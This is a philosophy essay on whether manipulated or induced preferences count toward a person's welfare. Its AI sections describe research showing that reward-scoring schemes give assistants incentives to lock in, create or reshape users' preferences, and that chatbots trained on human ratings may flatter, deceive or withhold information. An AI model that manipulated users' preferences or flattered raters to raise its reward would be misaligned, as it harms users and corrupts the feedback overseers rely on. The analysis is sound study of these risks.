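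Yu's theory does count that love, but it offers small children little protection. Suppose a pill would replace a four-year-old's wish to dance with an equally strong wish to sit quietly. If she has no desires about her own mind, the theory is neutral about the pill, as it is about the ice cream. It could count against the pill only if she will later mind having been altered, or if some other desire is at stake.

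Dementia raises the opposite problem, because preferences that were once central disappear. Franklin-Hall describes Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and is reasonably content in a care home. He walks around half undressed and does not mind, but his children know that he used to consider privacy essential to a dignified life. A presentist has to say that his modesty no longer matters. On Dorsey's theory it matters a great deal, because it was on his list for decades, and the illness has changed his preferences regardless of what his children now decide. His present contentment might then count for very little.

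Franklin-Hall proposes something between the two. He argues that we ordinarily go by people's current values because we treat them as a revision of their earlier ones. Even if someone's ideals have merely faded, we can ask why they no longer hold them. But if a person has lost the ability to understand why something mattered to them, they have not revised that value, so it remains theirs and counts alongside whatever they care about now. When old and current values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests asking what the person's earlier self, before the illness, would want if it observed and sympathised with their present self and knew it was about to take that self's place.

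This explains well why Mr. Amato's children should care about his privacy, but it doesn't apply to Marta. She still understands why the book mattered to her, and we can ask her why it no longer does. Franklin-Hall discusses an accident victim who forgets her past but can still think about the reasons behind her old values. In his view, although the victim isn't responsible for the original change, she is answerable for the values she goes on to hold, so her old ones no longer bear on her interests. By that standard, Marta's present values are her own, unless manipulation makes a difference, a question he leaves aside. The strongest case for honouring lost preferences depends on the person having lost a mental capacity that the drug did not take from Marta.

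### Lock-in and initial scoring

Initial scoring, which judges every moment by the preferences a person held at the start, is the closest AI counterpart to the presentist view. Carroll and colleagues argue that a common training method can amount to initial scoring. In this method, designers learn a reward function from a person's judgements and then train a system to maximise it over a long interaction. If a therapy chatbot learns what a patient approves of while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, it will keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Holding someone to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown is called lock-in. Asking the patient again later may not help, because he will repeat the preferences that the chatbot has kept in place.

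Carroll and colleagues show how a system can actively prevent change, using a video game in which a human and a robot cook together. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much the human likes each of two jobs. At 0 she cares only about delivering finished plates, and at 1 only about putting onions in pots. The reward is

R = change in the team's score + θ for each onion delivered + (1 − θ) for each plate delivered.

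Doing a job makes her like it more. Each onion she puts in a pot moves θ halfway towards 1, and each plate halves it. If she starts at 0, a single onion raises θ to 0.5, and she may begin to prefer onion work to plates. That would be a loss by her initial preferences, so a robot that uses initial scoring has an incentive to block her way to the pot, even when the onion would have raised the team's score. A robot that uses real-time scoring has the opposite incentive. Each dish takes three onions, so someone who likes onions has more to enjoy, and the robot may block the plates until she gives in and learns to like onion work.

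Initial scoring can still give an AI an incentive to *create* new preferences, even though it gives no credit for satisfying them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case they adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life, and each further step as a poet will be worth −10 to him. Initial scoring uses only the ambition he began with, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The assistant's score keeps rising, although after a hundred steps he is 1,000 units worse off by the preferences he then has.

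Derek's aversion to poetry is a side effect of the assistant giving him what he wanted. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, which they admit is somewhat implausible, the assistant changes a person's preferences in order to satisfy his initial ones. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than his target. An assistant that evaluates outcomes by his current target can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which is perfect by his initial preferences. By his new preferences, which take into account the anxiety and the missed target, the same two units are worth −5.

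Derek's case is also a problem for Sidgwick's and Dorsey's theories. Sidgwick's formula endorses the poet's life if Derek would still want it after vividly imagining how much he would hate it. Dorsey's theory, as Heathwood reconstructs it, cannot count the later aversion, because Derek will have it only if he becomes a poet. The restriction that rules out the pill for Faith therefore also rules out this reason for Derek to avoid poetry. Derek may already want not to be miserable, which would give him some reason to avoid it, but by stipulation he wants to be a poet more. A preference-affecting view that counts new frustrations as bad can explain what is wrong with the assistant's plan.

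### Scoring by the preferences someone would have had

Instead of fixing preferences at the start, a designer can use the inaction baseline and judge each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. This comes close to St. Jules's appeal to the attitudes people would otherwise have had. Carroll and colleagues call it natural-shift scoring and define it as

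Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where π_noop is the policy of never acting. For each step, the formula takes every condition θ the person might have been in without the system, and weights its verdict by how probable that condition would have been.

It avoids the worst of lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, and that he would return to his natural outlook after one step if left alone. The earlier numbers for his case then give:

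| What the system does | Initial scoring | Natural-shift scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Influences Bob at every step | 300 | −100 |
| Never influences him | −300 | −80 |
| Influences him once, then stops | −100 | 120 |

With initial scoring, he remains a conspiracy theorist permanently. Natural-shift scoring gives him what he wants at the first step but doesn't keep him a conspiracy theorist after that, because by the second step he would have stopped wanting it.

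Natural-shift scoring, however, changes nothing for Derek. Left alone, he would have kept his ambition and never acted on it, so his preferences would have stayed the same, and the assistant still makes him a poet. Clickbait causes a similar failure. Users would not have become disillusioned with the recommendations without it, so natural-shift scoring rates every later headline as if they still enjoyed clickbait.

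The baseline is also hard to define for a system that must always show people something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Even with a clear baseline, the preferences someone would have developed alone may not be good ones. Suppose a man is afraid of other people and, without help, would go on wanting to avoid them. A therapy chatbot that uses natural-shift scoring would score his first dinner with friends by the preferences he would have had without help.

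## The view that later endorsement can justify the change

A year after his first dinner with friends, the man who was afraid of other people may be glad that someone got him to go. Natural-shift scoring ignores his gladness, because he would never have felt it without help. On another view, his later endorsement can justify a change that he did not want at the time.

Many ordinary cases support this view. Sládeček (2021), in *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, counts compulsory schooling as a legitimate form of mild coercion, because pupils who would never have chosen to read Shakespeare come to understand why he is worth reading. A man with severe depression may refuse treatment because he is certain nothing will help, but be grateful after he recovers that he was treated anyway. Many parents say they could not have imagined how much they would love their children. If we judged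 all these changes by what people wanted beforehand, we would have to call many of them mistakes.

The later self also seems to know more. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people who have never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for them, and that becoming a parent may also change what they care about. But experience does not always make people better judges. Derek Parfit imagined poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse over time. Marta has lived with both the book and the bees, so she has more experience to draw on than most people, but she now compares the two using tastes that the drug gave her.

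### Dworkin's endorsement constraint

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known account of endorsement's role in a good life, first in his lectures "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990) and then in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). His endorsement constraint holds that nothing makes a person's life better unless that person endorses it. Will Kymlicka defends the same idea, writing (as quoted by Sládeček) that "No life goes better by being led from the outside" according to values the person rejects.

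Dworkin argued against critical paternalism, which pushes people into a life that others consider better. He thought this defeats itself. The state can make a man go to church every week, but if he never sees any value in going, his life is no better for it. Dworkin had no great objection to what he called volitional paternalism, which makes people do things that serve what they already want, as a seat-belt law does.

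The man might, however, come to value church *because* he had to go. Dworkin allows for this to some extent, accepting that adults may force children to practise music, since the children will probably be glad of it later and will lose little if they are not. But he excludes endorsement that comes from hypnosis, brainwashing or fear. In his view, a change that someone approves of still does not improve their life if the method used to bring it about weakened their ability to think critically about the change's merits.

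*Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994) criticizes Dworkin's limits on later endorsement as arbitrary. It also argues that he concentrates on people's deepest convictions, when many convictions are fairly unreflective and the law inevitably helps to shape them. This is a fair point about where our values come from, but it does not make it arbitrary to exclude brainwashing. People who can no longer ask whether a change was good for them are likely to approve of it either way, so their approval is very weak evidence that the change was good.

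It is harder to say whether the exclusion covers Marta. The drug did not affect her intelligence or memory. She can still explain why the book mattered, and she reasons as well as she ever did, though from a different starting point. Dworkin could reply that she cannot consider the change on its merits if the drug has already settled her conclusion. But no argument would persuade most parents that they should stop loving their children, and we do not usually think this makes their love suspect.

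Other philosophers look at how a person holds a value now. Wilkinson's *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003) mentions George Sher's argument that people can come to endorse an imposed value autonomously if they respond to the reasons for it. Wilkinson also reads L. W. Sumner as allowing that genuine endorsement can follow indoctrination. On that reading, Sumner's requirement that approval be authentic is less strict than it seemed earlier, and Marta's thanks might meet it.

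### Endorsement as a condition, a guarantee or evidence

People who appeal to later endorsement may be making any of these claims:

- **Necessary condition:** a change benefits someone only if they endorse it.
- **Sufficient condition:** if someone endorses a change, it benefits them.
- **Evidence:** someone's endorsement makes it more likely that the change benefits them.

Dworkin's constraint is only a necessary condition. Marta's life with the bees may meet it, but it doesn't follow that the bees are good for her, since Dworkin thinks people can be wrong about what makes a life good. So manipulation cases are only a weak objection to the constraint.

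According to Sládeček, Thomas Hurka thinks it is absurd to say that an activity loses all its value when the person doing it does not believe in it. Kafka, for example, was dissatisfied with work that we now regard as extraordinary. A defender of the endorsement requirement can answer that Kafka's novels could be great even if writing them was not good for *Kafka*. Hurka finds it more plausible that endorsement adds to the value of an activity without being required for it. But this weaker claim doesn't rule out paternalism. If endorsement doubled an activity's value, an unendorsed activity worth 10 would still be better than an endorsed one whose value rose from 4 to 8.

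Treating endorsement as sufficient leads to a much worse problem. Suppose Marta's friend regrets what he did and secretly gives her the antidote. She goes back to her book, is appalled at the lost year, and thanks him again. If later endorsement guarantees that a change was an improvement, then the drug improved her life by replacing the book with bees, the antidote improved it by reversing that change, and a second dose of the drug would improve it once more.

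To avoid the contradiction, we could say that the bees are better for Marta while she approves of them and the book is better while she approves of it. This is consistent, but it doesn't help her friend decide what to do when he is standing over her coffee, because she will approve of whichever life he gives her.

### How much approval tells us

To measure how much approval tells us, we can compare how often people approve after good changes with how often they approve after bad ones:

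odds that the change was good, given approval = odds beforehand × P(approval | good) / P(approval | bad).

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of change is good for people half the time, and that people approve of 80 per cent of the good changes and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 100 good changes and 100 bad ones, we would expect people to approve of 80 good ones and 20 bad ones. So when someone approves, the probability that the change was good rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

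| How the method affects approval | Approval after a good change | Approval after a bad change | Probability that an approved change was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends strongly on the result | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Approval is nearly automatic | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Approval is equally likely either way | 99% | 99% | 50% |

Marta's drug belongs in the last row if it would have made her grateful for any new passion. Her thanks then leave the probability that the change was good for her at 50 per cent. To find out more, we would have to look at something the drug did not control, and what counts depends on our theory of welfare. A hedonist would ask how much she enjoys her days, and a preference-satisfaction theorist would ask whether she is getting what she now wants.

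Complaints can be stronger evidence than approval. In the middle row, only 1 per cent of people complain after a good change and 10 per cent after a bad one, so a complaint lowers the probability that the change was good from 50 to about 9 per cent. This is a reason to take the occasional complaint seriously even when nearly everyone else approves. In the last row, however, complaints are equally rare after good and bad changes, so a complaint is not evidence of either.

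Even fairly reliable approval may not be enough to justify someone who interferes recklessly. Suppose only one in ten of his interventions does people good, and people later approve of 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Their approval then raises the probability that an intervention did good from 10 to only 31 per cent. Schooling is much more likely to be good to begin with, since we have other reasons to think that reading and arithmetic benefit people. Adults also aren't equally grateful for everything they had to learn. Someone may be glad to have learned to read but resent having had to learn Latin, which suggests that school doesn't make people grateful for whatever it teaches.

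Parenthood is a less clear case. Most parents would love their child whether or not becoming a parent was good for them, so their gladness may be closer to the automatic kind.

### People who change their minds

Wilkinson argues that no interpretation of the endorsement constraint gives sensible verdicts about people who change their minds about the value of their lives. Consider a pupil who hates her piano lessons and later treasures them, and a monk who is devoted to his life in a monastery for forty years and then loses his faith. The verdicts depend on when we require the endorsement:

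| When the person must endorse it | Were the lessons able to benefit the pupil? | Were the forty years able to benefit the monk? |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | No | Yes |
| At the end | Yes | No |
| At some time | Yes | Yes |
| At all times | No | No |

If endorsement has to come at the time, later gratitude cannot justify the lessons, and the defence of schooling fails. If a person's last opinion decides whether something was good for them, the monk can make forty years worthless by changing his mind in the final week of his life. Requiring endorsement throughout rules out nearly everything, since few people value everything they do at every moment.

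Requiring endorsement at some time gives the most plausible answers in both cases, but it provides very little protection against paternalism, because it doesn't rule out forcing anything on a person who eventually approves of it. It also allows that the bees benefit Marta.

Dworkin did not always defer to the later self. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he argued that the convictions people held before they developed dementia should take priority over what they want afterwards. Agnieszka Jaworska objected that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things. We could try to combine Dworkin's two positions by deferring to the latest opinion a person formed with their critical abilities intact. This might protect the old wishes of someone with severe dementia, but it would not protect Marta's, since her critical abilities seem intact.

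Wilkinson also objects that, for some serious mistakes about what is good in life, the constraint is either impossible to believe or so limited that it permits much of the paternalism Dworkin opposes. Suppose a man devotes himself to making money and thinks friendship is a waste of time. If friendship can't benefit him until he changes his mind, the constraint seems to give his mistake too much authority. But if he only needs to endorse having a good life, and friendship is in fact part of a good life, then pushing him towards other people satisfies the constraint. *Liberalism and Paternalism* makes a similar point about the line between critical and volitional paternalism, since anyone searching for the best way to live already wants to live well.

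Dworkin's main argument for the constraint appeals to integrity, by which he means living according to one's own convictions. Wilkinson points out that we do not ordinarily think other people can directly compromise someone's integrity. A man who goes to church under threat has not betrayed his principles the way he would have by going to impress his employer. Wilkinson also discusses a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion that his faith forbids. Dworkin holds that the man's right to autonomy requires doctors to give it to him. But the man is acting against his convictions by asking for it, so integrity and freedom of choice conflict in this case.

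Appealing to integrity does not help Marta much either. She lived by her convictions while she was writing, and in the spring she lives by the convictions she has then. If integrity means acting on the values one has at the time, the drug never interrupted hers. To object to the drug for undermining her integrity, we would need to say that integrity also involves some continuity between one set of convictions and the next.

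### When people are right to be glad

Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* that someone may reasonably be glad of a decision they should not have made. This problem differs from the one discussed so far, which is that later approval might be mistaken.

Harman starts with a case in which the reasoning seems excellent. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. If she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and if she sees the film, she will regret it. So she should work.

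Parfit gives the example of a teenager who decides to have a child at fourteen instead of waiting until she can give a child a better start. If she has the child now, she will love it and be glad that she did not wait, and there is nothing wrong with her judgement when she feels this way. But before she conceived, she had good reason to wait. Her later preference rests on her love for a particular person, a reason she could not have had in advance.

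Parents who decide whether to treat a baby's deafness face a similar problem, although the same child exists whatever they choose. If they do not treat it, they may come to love the adult their child has become, including the ways deafness has shaped that adult's life. They may then reasonably be glad that things turned out as they did. Harman denies that this makes leaving the baby untreated the right choice.

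These cases also suggest checking whether the person would be glad whichever option they got. When Harman chooses between the paper and the film, she will be glad after one choice and sorry after the other, so predicting her feelings helps her choose. Marta is glad of the bees because her friend intervened, but she would have been glad of the book if he had left her alone. Faith would also be content either way. When a person would be glad of whichever life they got, predicting that they will be glad does not help us choose between the two.

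Harman's examples apply only partly to Marta. It is easier to see why a mother should prefer the world that contains her child than why Marta should prefer the one that contains her four hives. Still, Marta has spent a year learning to keep bees, and she may have made friends through it. Her attachment to this life can be reasonable now even if it never gave anyone a reason to drug her.

Rosa Terlazzo's *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) defends a related claim about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to fit limited options. Sládeček describes a tradition in which girls who pursue higher education risk remaining unmarried or being expelled from their community. Some girls come to endorse the domestic role left to them. He thinks the state may offer these girls more options and challenge the tradition, but should not penalise those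 who accept the role after considering the alternatives.

Suppose one of these girls is now forty and loves the life she has. Terlazzo argues that once an experience has transformed someone, what they have adapted to may be better for them than the alternatives would now be. For this woman, running her household may well be better than starting an engineering degree she has no enthusiasm for. But at fourteen, she could have become someone who loved engineering through a different transformation, and that may have been the better prospect for her. So a preference can be good for her in retrospect even though it was objectionable in prospect. Terlazzo holds that this is possible on all the most widely accepted theories of well-being.

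This helps make sense of Marta's refusal of the antidote. She may be right that keeping her present life is now better for her than having another change forced on her, and her friend would be wrong to give her the antidote against her will. But he faced a different choice before he drugged her, when she still loved the book and it was still available to her. The argument doesn't establish that the book was the better prospect then.

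### Final scoring and training on approval

The most direct form of this view in AI is final scoring, which judges every step by the preferences the person has at the end. According to Carroll and colleagues, the rationale is that retrospective judgements are best because people generally refine what they want over time. But this leaves out the system's own influence on the person who will be judging.

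This view is attractive in the case of Diana, whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise when she is tired. Once energised, she is glad of the nudges, and most of us would agree with her. But Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so final scoring gives 300 for three steps of influence in both. Anyone who accepts Diana's later approval but rejects Bob's must rely on something other than the scores.

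Final scoring can also justify almost any treatment of a person in the meantime. In the earlier illustration, writing the book satisfied Marta by 5 units a month, or 1,800 over thirty years. A system could instead do nothing for her for 359 months and then, in the last month, give her a drug that makes her value each of the 360 months at 6. Final scoring gives this plan 360 × 6 = 2,160, so the system would choose it over helping her with the book. Real-time scoring would give no credit for the first 359 months, because she wasn't satisfied while she was living through them.

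A person cannot protect herself against this by giving instructions in advance. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that soothes a user's worries about her health. The user, Alice, first asks it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She meant the first request to bind her later self, but under final scoring it does not count if she ends up disowning it. The assistant therefore has an incentive to get her to disown it.

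Carroll and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, resembles final scoring. Developers train a chatbot with a preference model that has learned from people's comparisons of finished answers. People judge an answer after reading it, so the answer can affect their judgement. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter and deceive, since a chatbot can win a comparison by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

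The comparison is useful but inexact. A person hired to compare two answers about beekeeping may be misled about which is better, but what she wants from life probably won't change. She also reads both answers before choosing, so she judges them by the same preferences. Final scoring would instead judge each answer by the preferences that answer would have left her with.

The time scales also differ. The usual training rewards a single answer, and Carroll and colleagues also list it as an example of myopic, or short-sighted, scoring. A chatbot trained this way gets no direct reward for changing someone over a year. The training resembles final scoring more closely when users themselves give the ratings, when each rating covers a long conversation, and when developers train the system on the result of the whole exchange.

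Developers could ask people later, after they have seen the consequences. Some users of Claude, for example, came to regret messages it had drafted for them. *RLHS* proposes a version of this in which people see simulated consequences of an assistant's advice before they rate it. The customer who bought the wrong television would then discover the mistake and give the assistant a low rating. But Marta already knows what her friend did and what she lost as a result, and if he waited another year before asking, she would probably thank him again.

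## The view that a preference must have the right history

Another year would not change Marta's answer, so we might look instead at how she came to give it. Many philosophers think that a desire has authority only if it is the person's own, and that a drug slipped into someone's coffee cannot produce such a desire. They have developed this view mostly in work on autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, people are autonomous when they govern themselves instead of following desires that something outside them has imposed. It is hard to say what counts as imposing a desire, because nobody chooses all their desires from scratch.

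### Frankfurt's test and how manipulation defeats it

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, proposed a test of whether a desire is someone's own that doesn't depend on how the desire arose. People want to do things, but they also want to have some desires and not others. Frankfurt thought that someone is a person because they want a particular desire to move them to act. He describes an addict who wants both to take a drug and to refrain, and who wants to act on the desire to refrain. By taking sides, this addict makes that desire "more truly his own", and he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will. Another addict has the same craving but doesn't care which desire he acts on, so neither is more his own.

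The test gives a good answer to Parfit's drug. The person he addicts always regrets the addiction, so the morning craving is not the person's own, and satisfying it need not count as a benefit. The test also accepts Hansel, who conditions himself to work because he wants to be moved by a desire to work. (Frankfurt was writing about free will and not about welfare. Other philosophers later adopted his account as a model of autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain.)

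If Marta's friend had given her only a craving for beekeeping, she would have been like the unwilling addict, drawn to the hives while wishing she could write. But his drug also made her glad to have the new desire, so the desire passes the test of endorsement. Someone who can install a desire can also install approval of it. *Carving a Life From Legacy* (Cyr 2018) makes this point with the case of a man brainwashed into committing a terrible crime. Most of us would doubt that he acted freely, even if he wanted to be moved by the desire to commit it.

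Frankfurt accepted this result. In a later reply, he wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way." His only other condition was that the desire fit well with the rest of the person's mind, as Marta's does by the spring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a desire's being one's own, on this view, to an object's weight, which does not depend on how the object came to weigh that much.

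Alfred Mele's best-known case against Frankfurt's view, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is about two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it, while Beth cares about many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of it just as fully. Frankfurt has to treat the two women alike, but Mele thinks only Ann is living by her own values.

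Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, prefers an even starker version, in which someone who has worked hard to become exceptionally nice wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. He holds that a person is not morally responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

- For years, her values ruled out her even wanting to do that sort of thing.
- She was morally responsible for having those values.
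- Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values and made the action attractive.
- As a result, she cannot bring herself to act differently, or could do so only because of other values that the manipulation gave her.

Mele requires only that a person *lack* a history of this kind. He does not claim that implanted attitudes always remove responsibility. One of his characters, Phil, believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons change this belief overnight, and the next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele doubts that most readers would deny Phil credit for helping.

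Mele's conditions concern responsibility, and people benefit from many things they are not responsible for, so applying the conditions to Marta's welfare takes some care. Her old values also never ruled out keeping bees. The conditions better fit the morning she gave away her notes, because she may have been unable to want to do that before. They fit less well with each passing year, because they require the manipulation to be very recent.

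### Four accounts of a bad history

John Christman offered a more general condition in a 1991 article, *Autonomy and Personal History*. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must be at least minimally rational, free of self-deception and not influenced by anything that inhibits self-reflection. Christman's later work puts more weight on whether she would feel alienated from the desire on thinking critically about its origins. Roughly, a desire is hers if she would not reject it on learning how it arose. If a man stops disliking a colleague when he discovers that the dislike came only from a rival's false rumour, the dislike was not autonomous. By contrast, he would probably be pleased to learn that his love of fishing came from his grandfather.

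In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner makes welfare depend on people's authentic approval of their lives, meaning approval that is informed and autonomous. Missing information matters only if it would change the person's judgement. If a woman learns that her husband was unfaithful during years she thought were happy, Sumner leaves it to her to decide how much this matters. *Authentic Happiness* (Bognar 2010) argues that Sumner's conditions for authenticity commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism. But on Sumner's view, if brainwashing or indoctrination shaped the standards by which the woman judges her life, her judgement is not autonomous, even if she doesn't mind.

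In *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, Robert Noggle examines what conditioning leaves in the mind. In his example, a psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to feel a strong urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees someone in a necktie. Jill has the same urge, but in her culture mourners wear neckties and people greet them by barking. Noggle calls Jack's desire alien and Jill's authentic.

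Noggle rejects the obvious explanation, which is that Jack did not consent. Another psychologist conditions a woman called Gretel to want further conditioning. She then consents to it, but her consent does not make the resulting desires her own. Noggle's own explanation relies on what he calls a quasi-belief, which produces desires as a belief would but cannot be found by introspection or changed by argument. For example, he once cut himself with a knife while opening a box. When he started to open another box the following week, he felt a sudden urge not to touch the knife and drew back his hand, even though he still believed that the risk of a cut was low and acceptable.

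A desire is alien, on this account, if it comes from a quasi-belief that contradicts something the person believes. Jack's conditioning has left him with the quasi-belief that barking at ties prevents pain, which he knows to be false. Hansel's desire to work hard can also be alien, even though he arranged his own conditioning. Suppose he has a colleague give him a cookie whenever he works hard. If he is famished all day and the cookie is his only food, he acquires the quasi-belief that hard work relieves hunger. Once the cookies stop, he no longer believes this, so his continuing urge to work is alien. If he is well fed and the cookie makes him feel proud, the quasi-belief is that hard work raises his self-esteem. He also believes this, so his desire is authentic.

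The account is less helpful with Marta because it covers only desires that people derive from other desires, as Jack derives his urge to bark from his wish to avoid pain. Noggle admits that a full definition would have to cover basic desires too. Marta wants to keep bees for its own sake, and on Heathwood's theory desires of that kind are the ones that determine her welfare.

A desire can also have a suspect history without manipulation. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster counts a preference as adaptive only if the person is unaware of the process that fitted it to the available options. He contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which people work on their own desires, as Hansel does. He worries that utilitarianism gives full weight to the fox's new preference even though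 the fox holds it only because he could not reach the grapes. A government that followed the theory could satisfy its citizens by taking away options that they would then stop wanting.

Elster suggests a partial check: if someone wants to do something and is free to do it or not, then necessity has not shaped that want. By this standard Marta's preference is not adaptive, because she could have finished the book and still could. The girls Sládeček describes are a clearer case of adaptive preference, since they come to endorse a domestic role because their community may expel them if they study.

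| Condition on a desire | Marta's wish to keep bees | Hansel's wish to work | A girl's wish for the domestic life her community imposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: the person wants to be moved by it | Passes | Passes | Passes if she endorses it |
| Christman: she would not reject it on learning how it arose | Fails if we ask before the drug, passes if we ask in the spring | Passes | Depends on what she thinks after reflection |
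| Sumner: her judgement of her life is informed and autonomous | Fails | Passes | Depends on where upbringing becomes indoctrination |
| Noggle: no quasi-belief behind it contradicts her beliefs | Not covered | Depends on what the conditioning taught him | Fails if it comes from a fear she no longer believes in |
| Elster: lack of options did not shape it | Passes | Passes | Fails |

### Installing indifference to the past

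Christman's condition is open to the same objection that defeated Frankfurt's. Marta knows exactly how she came to want bees, and she doesn't mind. If her friend had worried that she would mind, he could have chosen a drug that made her indifferent to the history of her desires.

Christman can answer that Marta's reflection does not count, because the drug is influencing it. But she still reasons as well as ever, and the drug has changed how much she cares about the result. If any change in values that makes the past more acceptable inhibits reflection, then becoming more forgiving in middle age also inhibits it. If only damage to a person's ability to think inhibits reflection, Marta meets Christman's condition. Ronald Dworkin faces the same choice when he excludes endorsement that comes from brainwashing.

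We could put the question to Marta as she was before the drug, as Christman's original wording about resisting the development of a desire suggests. She would certainly have rejected a desire that arose this way. But her answer would then come from her original preferences, applied to the process instead of the outcome. The condition would also reject a change that someone once dreaded and later had good reason to accept. For example, a young man who would have been horrified to learn that patient argument would lead him to religion might well have resisted every step.

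The more secure response is to stop relying on the person's opinion of the history. A manipulator can change any attitude Marta has towards her past, but he cannot change what happened. If a theory excludes desires that arise from drugging someone against her will, a second drug cannot make those desires count. Sumner's requirement of autonomy and Mele's conditions both have this advantage. But their defenders have to say which histories are bad without appealing to what people think of those histories. Someone who recovers from severe depression after being treated despite his refusal has also had his outlook changed against his will, and few of us would want to discount everything he enjoys afterwards.

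### Whether ordinary upbringing fails too

Parents shape what their children care about before the children can consent or evaluate what is happening, much of it through praise, habit and example. Nobody has a good history if that requires self-government from the beginning. Garnett (2015) describes a related challenge from philosophers who think determinism rules out freedom. They ask those who disagree why it should matter whether natural forces or another person made people what they are, if people can be free in the first case.

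Mele's conditions avoid this problem because they apply only to someone who already had long-standing values and was responsible for them. A small child has no such values to overturn. But this also means the conditions can't be used to assess how people first acquire their values, as with the girl whose community brought her up for a domestic life and who never wanted anything else.

Even this way of drawing the line is hard to apply to young children. Mele imagines a kind boy called Mickey, who is just old enough to be responsible for what he does, and a little rascal called Mike. While Mike sleeps, manipulators replace his values with ones that match Mickey's, and the next morning he is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit. Michael McKenna disagrees, because he thinks it is "just dumb luck what values they start with". Mele replies with the reverse case,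 in which Mickey receives the rascal's values overnight and does something nasty. Blaming Mickey seems unfair, and Mele suggests that this is partly because Mickey had already learned from the results of his own behaviour and so had a small part in making himself kind.

That reply suggests a more modest difference between upbringing and the drug. A child who learns to share sees how other children respond, argues with her parents, and drops some of what they teach her, so her values develop partly in response to her own experience. Marta's thoughts and experiences played no part in what the drug did to her. The difference is one of degree, since some parents allow no argument and some communities conceal every alternative. A theory that relies on it must therefore treat a strict upbringing as a mild form of the same defect.

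Christman is more forgiving and accepts an upbringing if the adult can look back on it critically and still not reject the preferences it gave her. This view gives sensible verdicts about most people, but it also accepts any upbringing that taught her not to object to those preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that accounts of this type set quite stringent conditions on how such an endorsement comes about, and a defender will need those conditions to rule out such cases.

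### What years of induced satisfaction are worth

Even if Marta's wish to keep bees has the wrong history, she may still gain something from thirty happy years with her hives. In the earlier illustration, the book satisfied her by 5 units a month and the bees by 6, or 1,800 and 2,160 units over thirty years. Ignoring the momentary loss from the drugging itself, if induced satisfactions count for nothing, the drug leaves her 1,800 units worse off. If they count for half, her years with the bees are worth 1,080 units and she is 720 worse off. On a third view they count in full, so she is 360 better off, but her friend still owes her something for drugging her, just as a relative who sells your house without asking owes you an apology, and perhaps money, even if you turn out to prefer your new flat.

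The claim that satisfying induced desires counts for nothing is very hard to accept from Marta's point of view. If disease threatened her hives in the tenth year and a neighbour saved them, the claim would imply that the neighbour did her no good, apart from sparing her some distress. It also seems to imply that frustrating an induced desire does no harm. Suppose a drug gives a man a passionate wish to see his daughter succeed, and she then fails. We would not normally tell him that the failure is no loss to him because his wish came from a drug. A defender could discount only the satisfactions and count the frustrations in full, but would then have to explain why the same history disqualifies one and not the other.

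Noggle describes a comparison that shows why the claim can seem more plausible than it is. If Jack and Jill both took a drug that removed any distress they would feel if they could not bark, letting Jack bark would seem to have no value, but letting Jill greet the mourners would still seem valuable. If Marta took a similar drug, she could lose the hives without distress, but most people would still think she had lost something. By this test, her desire resembles Jill's more than Jack's. We may readily dismiss manipulated desires because of cases like Jack's, in which the person himself sees no point in what he wants.

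Noggle thinks that a desire theory should discount a conditioned desire when the quasi-belief behind it is false, for the same reason that it discounts desires based on mistaken beliefs. But if conditioning makes someone want to wash her hands to avoid an infection she doesn't believe in, and the infection is real, satisfying that desire benefits her. He still finds such desires repugnant because they bypass a person's reason. So we can object to Marta's having an implanted desire without denying that she benefits when it is satisfied.

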